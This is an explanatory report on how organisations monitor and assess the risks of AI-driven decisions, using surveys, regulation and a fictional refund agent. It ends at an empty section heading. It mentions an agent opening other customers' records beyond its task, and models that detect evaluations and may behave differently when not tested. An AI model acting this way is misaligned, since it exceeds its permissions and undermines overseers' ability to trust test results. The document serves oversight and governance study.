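# Monitoring and risk assessment of AI-driven decisions in organisations

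## What an organisation needs to see in an AI-driven decision

An AI-driven decision is one that an AI system recommends, makes or carries out for an organisation, such as setting a credit limit or issuing a refund. Organisations use monitoring and risk assessment to find out what effects these decisions are having and what effects they might have next. The need has grown with AI agents, which pursue a task over several steps using tools such as databases, email or payment systems, because agents take over long sequences of routine work. Unilever, the consumer-goods company, gets roughly 20 million orders a year, of which about 2 million still arrive as emails, PDFs, spreadsheets and photos of paper forms. Five AI agents now handle these, and an order that used to take 15 to 20 minutes to read, check and type in now takes about a minute and a half, as PYMNTS reported in *Unilever Cuts Order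 Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026). A clerk who processed an order by hand may well remember it, and her manager can ask her about it. If an organisation hands her work to software without building another way to know what happened, it lacks visibility, meaning that it cannot know which AI systems it runs, what they did, why, or with what result.

### A refund agent

In this fictional example, a retailer's AI agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, compares it with the returns policy, and pays or refuses. It may pay up to £200 on its own, but a member of staff must decide on larger refunds. One decision in a hundred is wrong, or 100 a month. Some customers receive refunds they weren't owed, and others are wrongly refused.

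A rarer failure is the agent going outside its task, for instance by opening another customer's records. This happens in one run in 1,000, or about ten runs a month (a run is one execution of an agent on one task). The two failures overlap very little. Even if all ten of those runs ended in a wrong decision, the other 90 wrong decisions would come from runs in which the agent stayed within its task. An agent can also open another customer's records and still pay the right refund to the right person.

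### How much the system does alone

Organisations give AI systems one of three levels of authority. The system may recommend an action and leave a person to decide and act, prepare an action and carry it out once a person approves, or act alone.

Researchers have drawn up finer scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading companies' own agents by risk, traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. ARC adopts its scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs everything the agent does, while an observer can only watch. The agent consults an approver only in risky situations specified in advance, and otherwise acts without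 asking. The refund agent works this way, since a £220 refund gets a human review (a person checks the decision before or after it takes effect) and a £180 refund gets none. The degree of delegation is therefore a property of each decision, and can vary within one system.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and they argue that this choice is separate from the agent's capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a simple one that only does sums run unsupervised in the background all day. That seems right, and it means the retailer can cut the £200 limit to zero without changing the model.

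The same setting can also move the other way, perhaps without much notice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. On business platforms, a person configures the triggers and limits while building the agent. Once in service, the agent often starts on an event such as a new email or a changed database entry, and works without human involvement. HubSpot's agent builder, Breeze, requires approval of actions by default, but agents on automatic triggers can run without it. A manager who saw the approval step in a demonstration could easily believe it is still there.

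It is hard to establish how much organisations delegate at each degree. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions with agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and still wrote that "we know surprisingly little" about real use. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, most of the actions studied were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction, such as messages to outside recipients, were irreversible. But software engineering dominated that usage, so it is weak evidence about refund desks.

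### Four things to see

When a person makes the final decision, she has at least seen the case. When the system acts alone, whatever the organisation knows has to come from records, and there are four separate things for it to know:

1. which AI systems exist in the organisation,
2. what they did,
3. why they did it,
4. what followed.

An organisation keeps track of its AI systems through an inventory, which lists the owner, purpose and permissions of each. The inventory's accuracy depends on what people report. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three practitioner workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a review of 87 papers. It notes that employees who have approved AI tools may still put some queries to services on their personal accounts. This is a form of shadow AI, the use of AI tools or agents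 without the organisation's approval or knowledge. If one of the retailer's staff pastes a complaint into a private chatbot account and follows the advice, they have made an AI-driven decision using a system that is not in the inventory.

Even a complete inventory does not record what the systems did. The entry for the refund agent shows that it may read the order database, but not which orders it read on Tuesday afternoon. To find that out, the retailer needs a trace, which is an ordered record of the inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results in a run. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to produce detailed records of their own activities automatically, which no human employee does. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only ten provided detailed traces of their actions, and six showed summarised reasoning without the detail of tool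 calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a limit. For many of the business products, public documents did not make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs. These counts are based on documentation up to the end of 2025, not on tests of the agents, so some products may record more than their makers advertise.

Suppose the retailer has the trace of a refused claim, which shows that the agent read the message, fetched the order, opened the returns policy, and wrote that the claim came after the 30-day limit. The trace gives the retailer a stated reason, but the model generated that reason just as it generated the refusal, and something else in the input may have caused the refusal. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) distinguishes visibility from explainability, which is whether anyone can understand why a system produced a particular output.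 An organisation that has to answer for its decisions needs some of both, but *Governing AI Agents* calls current agents black boxes despite their detailed records.

Even when a failure is obvious, its cause, including any part AI played, can remain in dispute. In March 2026 Amazon's retail site had several severe outages in a week, one of which blocked checkout and account access for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a business-school article with the same title as the other work, reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" connected with AI-assisted code changes. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and attributed the root cause to an engineer's action rather than faulty AI-written code.

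Even if the retailer can also see the agent's reason for refusing the refund, it cannot tell from the run alone whether the refusal was correct. The agent refused because the order file gave a delivery date 34 days before the claim, and the policy allows 30. Every step in the trace is in order and the reasoning is sound, but the courier had recorded the delivery a week early. The customer had claimed on day 27 and was owed the money. Finding this error takes ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome against which someone can judge a decision, and that has to come from outside the run. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that ground truth for systems in use is often late, expensive or unavailable. Customers who are wrongly refused may complain, but those who are wrongly paid have every reason to keep quiet, so a retailer that learns of its errors only through complaints will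 come to believe that its agent is too strict.

### Who holds which part of the knowledge

The retailer could not collect all this alone, because it did not build most of the system. A developer trains the model. A vendor, sometimes the same company, turns the model into a product with templates and connections to other software. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and contributes the returns policy, the customer data and the permissions.

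Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product of the platform and its business customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed. The platform cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use its agents, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour. HubSpot's product selects the model automatically, so a customer may not know which model produced a given decision. Explaining a single wrong refusal might require information from all the parties. The developer may know that a recent model version misreads certain date formats, the vendor may hold the log of tool calls, and only the retailer can find out when the parcel arrived.

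Developers also see only part of what happens when their models are used. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can learn how it is used by analysing traffic, as Anthropic did with its public interface. Rao and colleagues quote the view that a developer does not know how its model is used unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. That is too strong for a developer with access to the traffic, but such a developer still could not check the outcome of a decision. It could see the refusal go out but could not check the delivery date.

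Sharing this information would help, but companies have some legitimate reasons not to. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent, and vendors make privacy commitments to their business customers. Public documents provide little of the missing information. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, and for the business products they found nothing for 69 of 104 entries. Paying customers may get more under contract. Information is less divided between companies when one company controls both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, but most agents in the index run on another company's model.

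### Risk assessment, monitoring and audit

A risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and what the organisation will do about it. Monitoring measures what is happening while the system is in use. An audit is a check of either one by someone who did not carry it out.

Risk assessment, monitoring and auditing each use what the others find. Suppose a retailer's risk assessor notes before launch that an AI agent might open the wrong customer's records, and guesses that this will happen once in 100,000 runs. The monitoring team then counts these cases. At 10,000 runs a month, they should see one in ten months. They see ten in the first month, so her estimate was too low by a factor of a hundred, and she has grounds to restrict the agent to one customer's file at a time. Later, an auditor from outside both teams samples the raw traces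 to check whether the count was complete and whether anybody acted on the ten cases. If he finds cases that the monitoring missed, both the monitoring rule and the risk estimate that relied on it have to change.

Rao and colleagues give several reasons why even a careful assessment before launch is not enough. An AI system may respond differently to the same input at different times, and a controlled test leaves out most of the variety of real use. Some models have even detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently outside the test. Monitoring shows whether the risks identified beforehand occur, and its findings are used to improve the design and the tests.

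Internal monitoring is harder to trust when the people who run a system also report on it. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". The usual solution is an independent auditor, provided that the auditor gets the raw records and not a summary from the team under review. Who must carry out which checks depends on the country and the sector.

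### Why ordinary software monitoring is not enough

Companies have long monitored software by tracking latency (how long a response takes), availability, the volume of work, the load on the machines and the rate of errors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, explains that these measures are not enough for AI systems, which can stay available and return technically valid responses while their accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse. This is called a silent failure, because users are harmed without the software raising an error. Rao and colleagues similarly distinguish operational monitoring, which checks that the service is running consistently, from functionality monitoring, which checks that the system still works as intended.

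A conventional program that cannot find an answer tends to stop or display an error, but a chatbot may produce an answer anyway. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after his flight, although the airline's policy required approval before travel. SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* reports that the reply linked to the real policy, which contradicted it. Air Canada had to pay the refund in 2024. A dashboard of response times and error rates would have shown that conversation as a success.

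Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model's output, the agent's steps, the servers, and the business process that uses the result. Any one layer can fail while the others appear to work. The courier's wrong delivery date is a fault in the data. The model reasons correctly from that date, the agent makes only permitted tool calls, and the servers run perfectly, but the harm appears in the business process, where the customer does not get her money. When the agent opens a stranger's file, the fault is in the agent's steps, and if the refund was right, the business process shows no sign of trouble.

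So the retailer has to monitor the agent's decisions as well as the system that produces them. Continuous monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, with thresholds that trigger a review. The retailer compares each new measurement with a baseline, which is a record of past or expected behaviour. If the agent refused 12% of claims in spring and refuses 19% in June, the spring figure is the baseline. The rise may be due to drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, the dates supplied by a new courier may mean something different. Behavioural analysis compares what the agent does with its normal conduct or with rules for what it may do, and it could detect the agent's use of the stranger's file even if the refund was correct.

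Both methods produce alerts that someone has to read. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real problems. A monitor can have a low false alarm rate and still have low precision when problems are rare. If only ten of 10,000 runs are out-of-task, most of the runs it flags may be harmless. Monitoring of this kind costs more than a dashboard, and a manager who reports that her company "monitors its AI" may mean anything from these methods to a screen showing that the servers are running.

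## What surveys say about how many organisations monitor and assess their AI

Researchers mostly estimate how many organisations monitor their AI by asking managers. Between a fifth and two thirds of organisations say they do, depending on the question. Some of that range reflects real differences between organisations, but much of it comes from how the questions are worded and who is asked.

### Rules before use, fewer checks afterwards

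The most useful survey is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms. It was the two regulators' fourth survey of the industry. The law firm Burges Salmon said when the survey opened that participation was voluntary. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies responded. Of these, 105 completed the full questionnaire, including its detailed questions about AI agents.

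DIGIT reports that 94% of the 105 firms had firmwide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported periodic reviews and leakage testing, which checks whether a system gives away confidential data. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that 84% had a central forum for AI governance or model risk. Firms also widely reported human approval, reviews before deployment and due diligence on vendors. A firm with an agent like the retailer's could easily have a policy that covers the agent and a committee that approved it, without anyone having counted its wrong refusals since.

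The share of firms that monitor AI decisions could be lower or higher than "around half", because Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes the controls in this comparison as data-risk controls. If firms understood the question that way, a firm could report ongoing monitoring because it watches for leaks of customer data, without ever checking a decision against ground truth. Other firms may check decisions under another heading and not have mentioned it here.

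The monitoring figure also leaves out at least 64 firms that use AI. The survey found that 86% of its 196 firms use AI, which is about 169 firms, and at most 105 of those answered the detailed questions. If none of the missing 64 monitors its systems, the share among all the AI users falls to about 31%, and if all of them do, it rises to about 69%. The true share is probably well inside those limits. But the missing firms may well monitor less, because a firm that fills in the long version of a voluntary questionnaire probably has somebody in charge of AI who can answer it.

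The 105 also seem to be keen users of agents. Four fifths of them had deployed agents when surveyed, whereas Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) put the share of financial firms experimenting with agents at 52% in April. The two samples differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only a hint about the 105.

In the same survey, the regulators asked separately about AI systems that firms built and systems that they bought. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems developed in-house, and 24% for systems from third parties. For third-party systems that firms rated highly material (most important to the business), Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. A contract can require a vendor to report faults, but it doesn't enable the firm to see them itself. Third parties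 supplied 53% of all highly material systems, up from 35% two years earlier. If that rise is real, firms are buying a larger share of their most important systems from outside, and they understand those systems less well than the ones they build.

### What counts as governance

Surveys outside UK finance cover more countries and industries, but their questions tend to be vaguer. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 report *State of AI in the Enterprise*. All were directly involved in their organisation's AI programme. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents.

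Deloitte gives examples of what the other organisations lack: clear boundaries between decisions an agent may make alone and those that need approval, real-time monitoring that flags anomalies, and audit trails that record the full chain of an agent's actions. The 21% figure combines all of these. Suppose the retailer, which has a boundary at £200, also keeps a full trace of every run but checks the traces only once a month. Two of its managers could honestly give different answers about whether its governance is mature.

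Some of the remaining 79% may also have little to govern. Only 74% of Deloitte's respondents expected their company to use agents even moderately by 2027, and a company with one trial agent in its marketing department has no pressing need for a mature governance model. The result does not mean that 79% of organisations do not monitor their agents.

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes standards and sells certification, asked about more concrete practices. Its October 2025 report, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*, combined two global polls of more than 850 senior business leaders with an AI-assisted analysis of over 100 annual reports. In the polls, 30% of leaders said their organisation had a process for assessing AI risks and the measures against them, which is the most direct figure available on risk assessment. 29% said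 they had a process for managing AI incidents promptly, and a third said they had one for logging concerns or inaccuracies.

Only 24% had an AI governance programme (34% among large enterprises), but 47% said that they controlled AI through formal processes. If both percentages refer to the same leaders, at least 23% of them have formal processes for controlling AI but no governance programme. This is possible because a form that a manager signs before buying a chatbot is a formal process. The share of businesses that "govern" their AI is therefore 24% or 47%, depending on the survey question.

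BSI also found that 24% of businesses monitor employees' use of AI tools. This figure covers shadow AI, not AI-driven decisions. A company may log every visit its staff make to ChatGPT without checking whether its own AI refund agent pays the right people.

Questions about confidence have a similar problem. In March 2026 SaaScada, which sells core banking software, surveyed 150 innovation leaders at UK banks. The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* reports that 12% were very confident that their bank could explain and justify its AI-driven decisions to regulators. The other 88% include anyone who was fairly confident. Only 31% of the leaders said that their bank was deploying any AI in core operations or decision-making, so many of the rest may have had few such decisions to explain.

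### How much AI acts without review

Two surveys from 2026 seem to contradict each other about how much organisations let AI do alone. The research company Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers for the technology consultancy Avanade. All worked at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, in seven sectors and three world regions. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that more than half said their teams' AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The figure was 59% for conversational AI and virtual agents, 56% for three other kinds of AI, and 54% for standalone generative tools. In the UK financial survey, 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy.

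Most of this conflict disappears once the wording is compared. The Bank of England and the FCA offered four levels of authority, and firms could report more than one. DIGIT gives the results:

- 80% had agents that support a person's decision,
- 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules,
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions,
- 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

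Avanade's figure covers agents that act within rules and those with more autonomy, so it should be compared with the share of UK firms that reported at least one of the last three levels. That share is between 46% (if every firm with conditional or broad autonomy also had agents acting within rules) and 70% (if no firm reported more than one of the three levels). Avanade's 54% to 59% falls inside that range.

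The refund agent with the £200 limit shows how this happens. A manager at the retailer would answer yes to Avanade's question, but on the regulators' scale she would report predefined rules or conditional autonomy, not broad autonomy. The same agent would therefore count towards the majority in Avanade's survey but not towards the 2% in the regulators' survey.

The samples also differ. The UK figures cover only agents, while Avanade's respondents were answering about AI in a wide sense, including robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps such as copying figures from invoices into a ledger. Companies buy that software so that nobody has to review each step. It is a little odd that managers gave such similar answers for such different technologies, with 56% for invoice-copying software and 54% for text generators. They may have been reporting a general impression of AI at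 their company more than the settings of any particular system. Help Net Security similarly notes that the figures capture what managers believe is running.

UK financial firms seem cautious about high-stakes decisions. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. But the gap between 2% and 59% does not measure that caution, as another result from the same industry shows. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, which found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, gave the agents autonomy. The share of financial firms whose agents have autonomy is therefore either 2% or 58%, depending on how autonomy is defined.

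An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), separates the two meanings. In it, 53% of organisations let agents act autonomously on low-risk tasks, with human review for riskier ones, and 13% reported fully autonomous operation. These figures suggest that a large share of organisations now let some AI act within limits without a person checking each action, while few let it act without limits. They don't show how many organisations monitor the results. A retailer, for example, can let its agent pay small refunds unreviewed and still compare a sample of them with courier records every week.

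### Confident organisations that keep finding agents

The best-known figures on visibility also come from the Cloud Security Alliance's April survey, in which 68% of organisations reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents and 82% had discovered shadow agents in the past year. Both figures appear on the Alliance's page for the report, but the public summary gives no sample size. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, sells software that discovers agents and other non-human accounts on company networks.

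The two percentages add up to 150%, so if both are shares of the same group of organisations, at least 50% of that group were highly confident and had also found an agent they had not known about. That minimum is nearly three quarters of the highly confident organisations.

It is unclear whether this makes the confident organisations wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) specifies that the 82% had found at least one agent or workflow that security or IT did not previously know about. A company with 500 agents in its inventory that finds one more has missed very little, and the team that built that agent knew about it even if the security department did not. A company that searched thoroughly, found twelve unknown agents and registered them has good reason to be more confident now than before.

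The 18% that found no unknown agents may include some organisations that never searched for them. The discovery figure may therefore understate how many organisations had unknown agents, and finding none does not show that an organisation has good visibility.

The Alliance distinguishes operational visibility, a reasonable sense of what is running, from assurance, which requires confidence that every agent is known and under control. That seems the right way to read the two findings. The 68% may well know enough to run their agents from day to day, but they cannot vouch for the completeness of their inventory from their own impression of it, because they would not know about any agents missing from it. A self-report of high visibility is therefore weak evidence that an organisation can list its AI systems. It is weaker still as evidence about what those systems did or whether their decisions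 were right, since the survey question did not separate these.

The answer also depends on which employee gets the questionnaire. In Avanade's survey of business managers, 31% reported unapproved AI tools in use, far below the 82% with newly discovered agents, but the two surveys put different questions to different people. Some managers know about shadow AI because they use it themselves. One, at a healthcare company in Canada, told the researchers, "I do upload our business and company information to my AI app." That company's security department might truthfully report in a survey that it had found no unapproved AI use.

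### Did practice change, or only the answers?

BSI's polls give reason for caution in using repeated surveys to judge whether organisations are getting better at monitoring and assessing their AI. In October 2025, half of the leaders said that they included AI-related risks in their compliance programmes, down from 60% six months earlier. Over roughly the same period, the share who knew where their organisation got the data used to train its AI fell from 35% to 28%.

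Chance is unlikely to explain either fall. If BSI drew about 850 leaders at random for each poll, a result near 55% would shift by more than five points through chance only about once in twenty times. If the 850 were split equally between the two polls, that threshold would be about seven points. The ten-point fall exceeds both thresholds. The seven-point fall on training data is also larger than chance would usually produce, though only just if the polls were the smaller size.

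The change may have been in companies' practices. Companies that bought new AI systems over the summer may not have extended their compliance programmes to cover them or asked the vendors about training data. In that case, the figures would reflect a real loss of control during a period of fast buying. That would fit with the finding that 62% of leaders planned to increase their investment in AI.

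The companies may instead have stayed much the same while the answers changed. The second poll may have reached a different mix of countries and industries. Some organisations may have moved AI risk from the compliance programme to a separate AI programme, which would lower the figure while improving the control. Leaders may also have learned more about AI and become stricter in judging their own arrangements. For example, a leader who was sure in February where the training data came from may have been less sure by the autumn because she had found out how little the vendor had told her.

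The published figures do not show how much of the fall each of these explanations accounts for. Changes in measurement seem the more likely cause of much of it, because organisations seldom drop a risk from a compliance programme within six months while spending more on what creates it. Either way, a ten-point change between two rounds of a poll like this is not good evidence that monitoring has improved or worsened.

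The regulators' surveys have the same problem over a longer period. The share of UK financial firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but Legal 500 warns that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the last two surveys. The unit of counting changed too. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, made up 17% of AI use cases, while the 2026 survey reported that generative AI made up 56% of AI systems. A bank that uses one chatbot for five purposes might count five use cases but only one system. An increase this large is surely real, but a growth rate calculated from those two figures would be unreliable.

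### Comparing answers within one survey

The table sets the main surveys side by side, with the interests of whoever paid for them.

| Survey | Sponsor's interest | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, in DIGIT | Supervises the firms that answered | 105 UK financial firms that completed the full survey | 94% have AI policies; around half report ongoing monitoring |
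| Deloitte | Sells consulting | 3,235 leaders involved in their organisation's AI programme | 21% have mature governance of agents |
| BSI, in Infosecurity Magazine | Sells standards and certification | More than 850 senior business leaders | 24% have a governance programme; 30% have a process for assessing AI risks |
| Avanade, in Help Net Security | Sells technology consulting | 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million | 87% want better approval, monitoring and control |
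| Token Security, in Cloud Security Alliance | Sells discovery of agents | Organisations; number not in the public summary | 68% highly confident in visibility; 82% found shadow agents |

Commercial sponsors can get a helpful result by choosing what to ask, without inventing anything. Few managers would tell a researcher that their company's controls need no improvement, so Avanade's 87% was likely to be high. The same percentage of respondents said that AI projects needed faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted approval, monitoring and control to be more effective. About 79% of all respondents therefore agreed that sign-off should be both quicker and more effective. Both can be true, but people also tend to agree with any sensible proposal in a questionnaire.

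The two regulators have nothing to sell, but firms have a reason to describe their controls favourably to their own supervisor. All five surveys rely on what organisations report about themselves, and nobody checked the organisations' records to see whether the answers were right.

The percentages also have different denominators, so it is risky to compare figures from separate surveys. Avanade's finding that 25% had lost visibility, control or track of agent permissions applies only to companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 65% of organisations had an incident involving agents, and data exposure was an effect for 61%. The 61% appears to be a share of the organisations with incidents, which would mean that about 40% of all the organisations surveyed had an exposure.

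The share of firms that monitor their AI can also differ greatly from the share of AI systems that are monitored. Lewis Silkin reports that the ten largest respondents to the UK survey accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones. Most of the highly material systems are therefore monitored if all ten firms are in the half that monitors and they monitor everything, but most are unmonitored if all ten are in the other half.

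Comparisons within a single survey avoid much of this problem, because the same people answered every question for the same sponsor. If respondents exaggerate, they probably exaggerate about their policies as well as their monitoring, so the gap between the two answers is more trustworthy than either answer alone. The gap is in the same direction each time. In UK finance, 94% had policies but only around half had ongoing monitoring. Among BSI's business leaders, 47% had formal control of AI but 30% had a process for assessing its risks. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of organisations reviewed agents' permissions and 59% clearly documented what each agent was for, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring one. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA's separate review found some firms had deployed AI before setting up clear governance.

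Results also differ consistently by company size. BSI found that governance programmes were more common at large enterprises. In Avanade's survey, 90% of respondents at companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion wanted better controls, compared with 70% at companies above $5 billion. This is unsurprising, since larger companies can afford specialists, but results from a survey of only big companies will probably overstate how well smaller ones govern their AI.

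The surveys indicate that organisations are more likely to have rules for AI and require approval before its use than to check what it does afterwards, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The regulators' figure of around half is the best available estimate for ongoing monitoring. It is probably too high for organisations in general, because it comes from firms in a closely supervised industry that volunteered to take part and reported on their own practices. A firm could also be counted as monitoring its AI if it only checked its systems for data leaks once a quarter.

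## What regulators require and what they find inside firms

Regulators can ask for a firm's monitoring records and question the staff responsible for reading them, while surveys rely on what managers say about monitoring. Financial regulators in Australia and the UK published findings from inside firms in 2026, and auditors in New York checked how well the city enforces a law on hiring software. What examiners look for depends on firms' legal requirements, which are often quite general for AI-driven decisions.

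### What the rules ask for

The most detailed duties are in the European Union's AI Act. They apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, judging whether someone is creditworthy, and pricing life or health insurance. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it,
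- monitor how the system operates, on the basis of those instructions,
- suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, and report serious incidents,
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

Instructions from the provider, the company that supplies the system, shape what the deployer watches for. If the provider holds the log of tool calls, the deployer may have few records to keep. Financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that EU financial law already imposes on them.

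Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a risk assessment before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm and in what way, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. A retailer that screened job applicants with AI would have duties under Article 26 but not normally under Article 27. Its refund agent would probably fall under neither, because refunds are not on the high-risk list.

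These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The main US guidance on model risk for banks excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the guidance, banks should check that a model's design is sound, monitor the model, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. AI models that are neither generative nor agentic remain covered,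 according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical credit score but not an agent that reads an applicant's documents and enters the figures. If the agent enters pre-tax income where the model requires after-tax income, the bank could follow the guidance closely and still lend to people who cannot repay, at least until the defaults show up in the model's results.

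The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. The OCC states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, although KPMG (2026) notes that they still can when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. Banks still cannot ignore the risks of their agents. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote that leaves banks to choose controls for excluded systems through their own risk management. The three agencies also plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

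Organisations that no such rule covers can adopt a voluntary standard. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends monitoring a system's behaviour in production and planning for user feedback, appeals, incidents and the system's retirement. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI against which outside auditors can certify an organisation, requires the organisation to decide what to monitor, how and when, and to document how it will monitor a system's performance. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of cases to check, so two retailers could both follow ISO/IEC 42001 even if one checked 400 refunds a week and the other 40 a year.

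### Inside large Australian firms

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and most superannuation trustees, which run the country's pension funds. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, APRA examined a selected group of the largest of these firms in late 2025, partly through interviews. On 30 April 2026 it wrote to every firm it regulates about the results. APRA (2026) found that all the firms it examined were adopting AI, and that many were trying or introducing it in work such as processing loan applications, sorting insurance claims and stopping fraud.

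Boards were keen on the benefits, but many directors did not yet know enough about the technology to challenge what managers told them. APRA also saw boards relying too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, without looking closely at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. For example, a vendor's slides might show the refund agent's average accuracy across all the vendor's customers, but not how often the agent opens the wrong person's records at the director's own company.

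Once systems were in use, few firms had continuous monitoring or validation that would reveal drift, bias or a failed control in good time. Most relied on samples and on checks at a single point in time. Suppose the retailer's auditors check 200 runs once a year, and the refund agent goes outside its task in one run in 1,000. The sample then has only about an 18% chance of including such a run. If the courier starts recording dates differently a week after the audit, the next check is almost a year away.

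APRA calls both methods ill suited to AI, but the long wait between checks seems to be the bigger problem. If the auditors checked 200 runs every week, they would soon notice wrong decisions rising from 1% to 5%, because the number in each sample would go from about two to about ten. They would still miss most of the out-of-task runs.

Many risk and internal audit teams also lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, particularly agents and automated decisions, so they often checked a system only after it was running.

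Firms had not adapted their data access systems to AI agents either. Companies designed these systems for employees, who each have an account, a manager and a leaving date. If the refund agent works through an account that staff also use, the access log may show that the account opened a stranger's file but not whether a person or the agent did it. Many firms also had no technical means of preventing staff from using AI tools outside approved controls, and relied on written policy or on finding out afterwards.

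Outside suppliers made the gaps harder to close. Some firms depended heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace a critical provider. APRA found little evidence of contracts with specific terms on audit rights, model updates or notice of incidents. If British contracts are similar, the heavy reliance on vendor contracts in the UK regulators' survey looks less reassuring. A retailer whose contract does not require notice of a model update may learn of one only when customers complain.

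In October 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, published *Beware the gap* (Report 798), a review of 624 uses of AI, current or in development, at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness to consumers or bias. ASIC warned that governance could fall further behind as firms adopted more AI.

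APRA's findings suggest that this is what happened, though the comparison is loose because the two regulators chose their firms separately and have different concerns. ASIC also published counts, while APRA wrote of "many", "some" and "few" firms without stating how many it had examined, so its letter can't be used to calculate what share of large Australian firms monitor for drift. Still, ASIC seems to share APRA's view, since Sparke Helmore reports that ASIC's open letter of 8 May 2026 echoed APRA's message.

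### What the FCA saw in Britain

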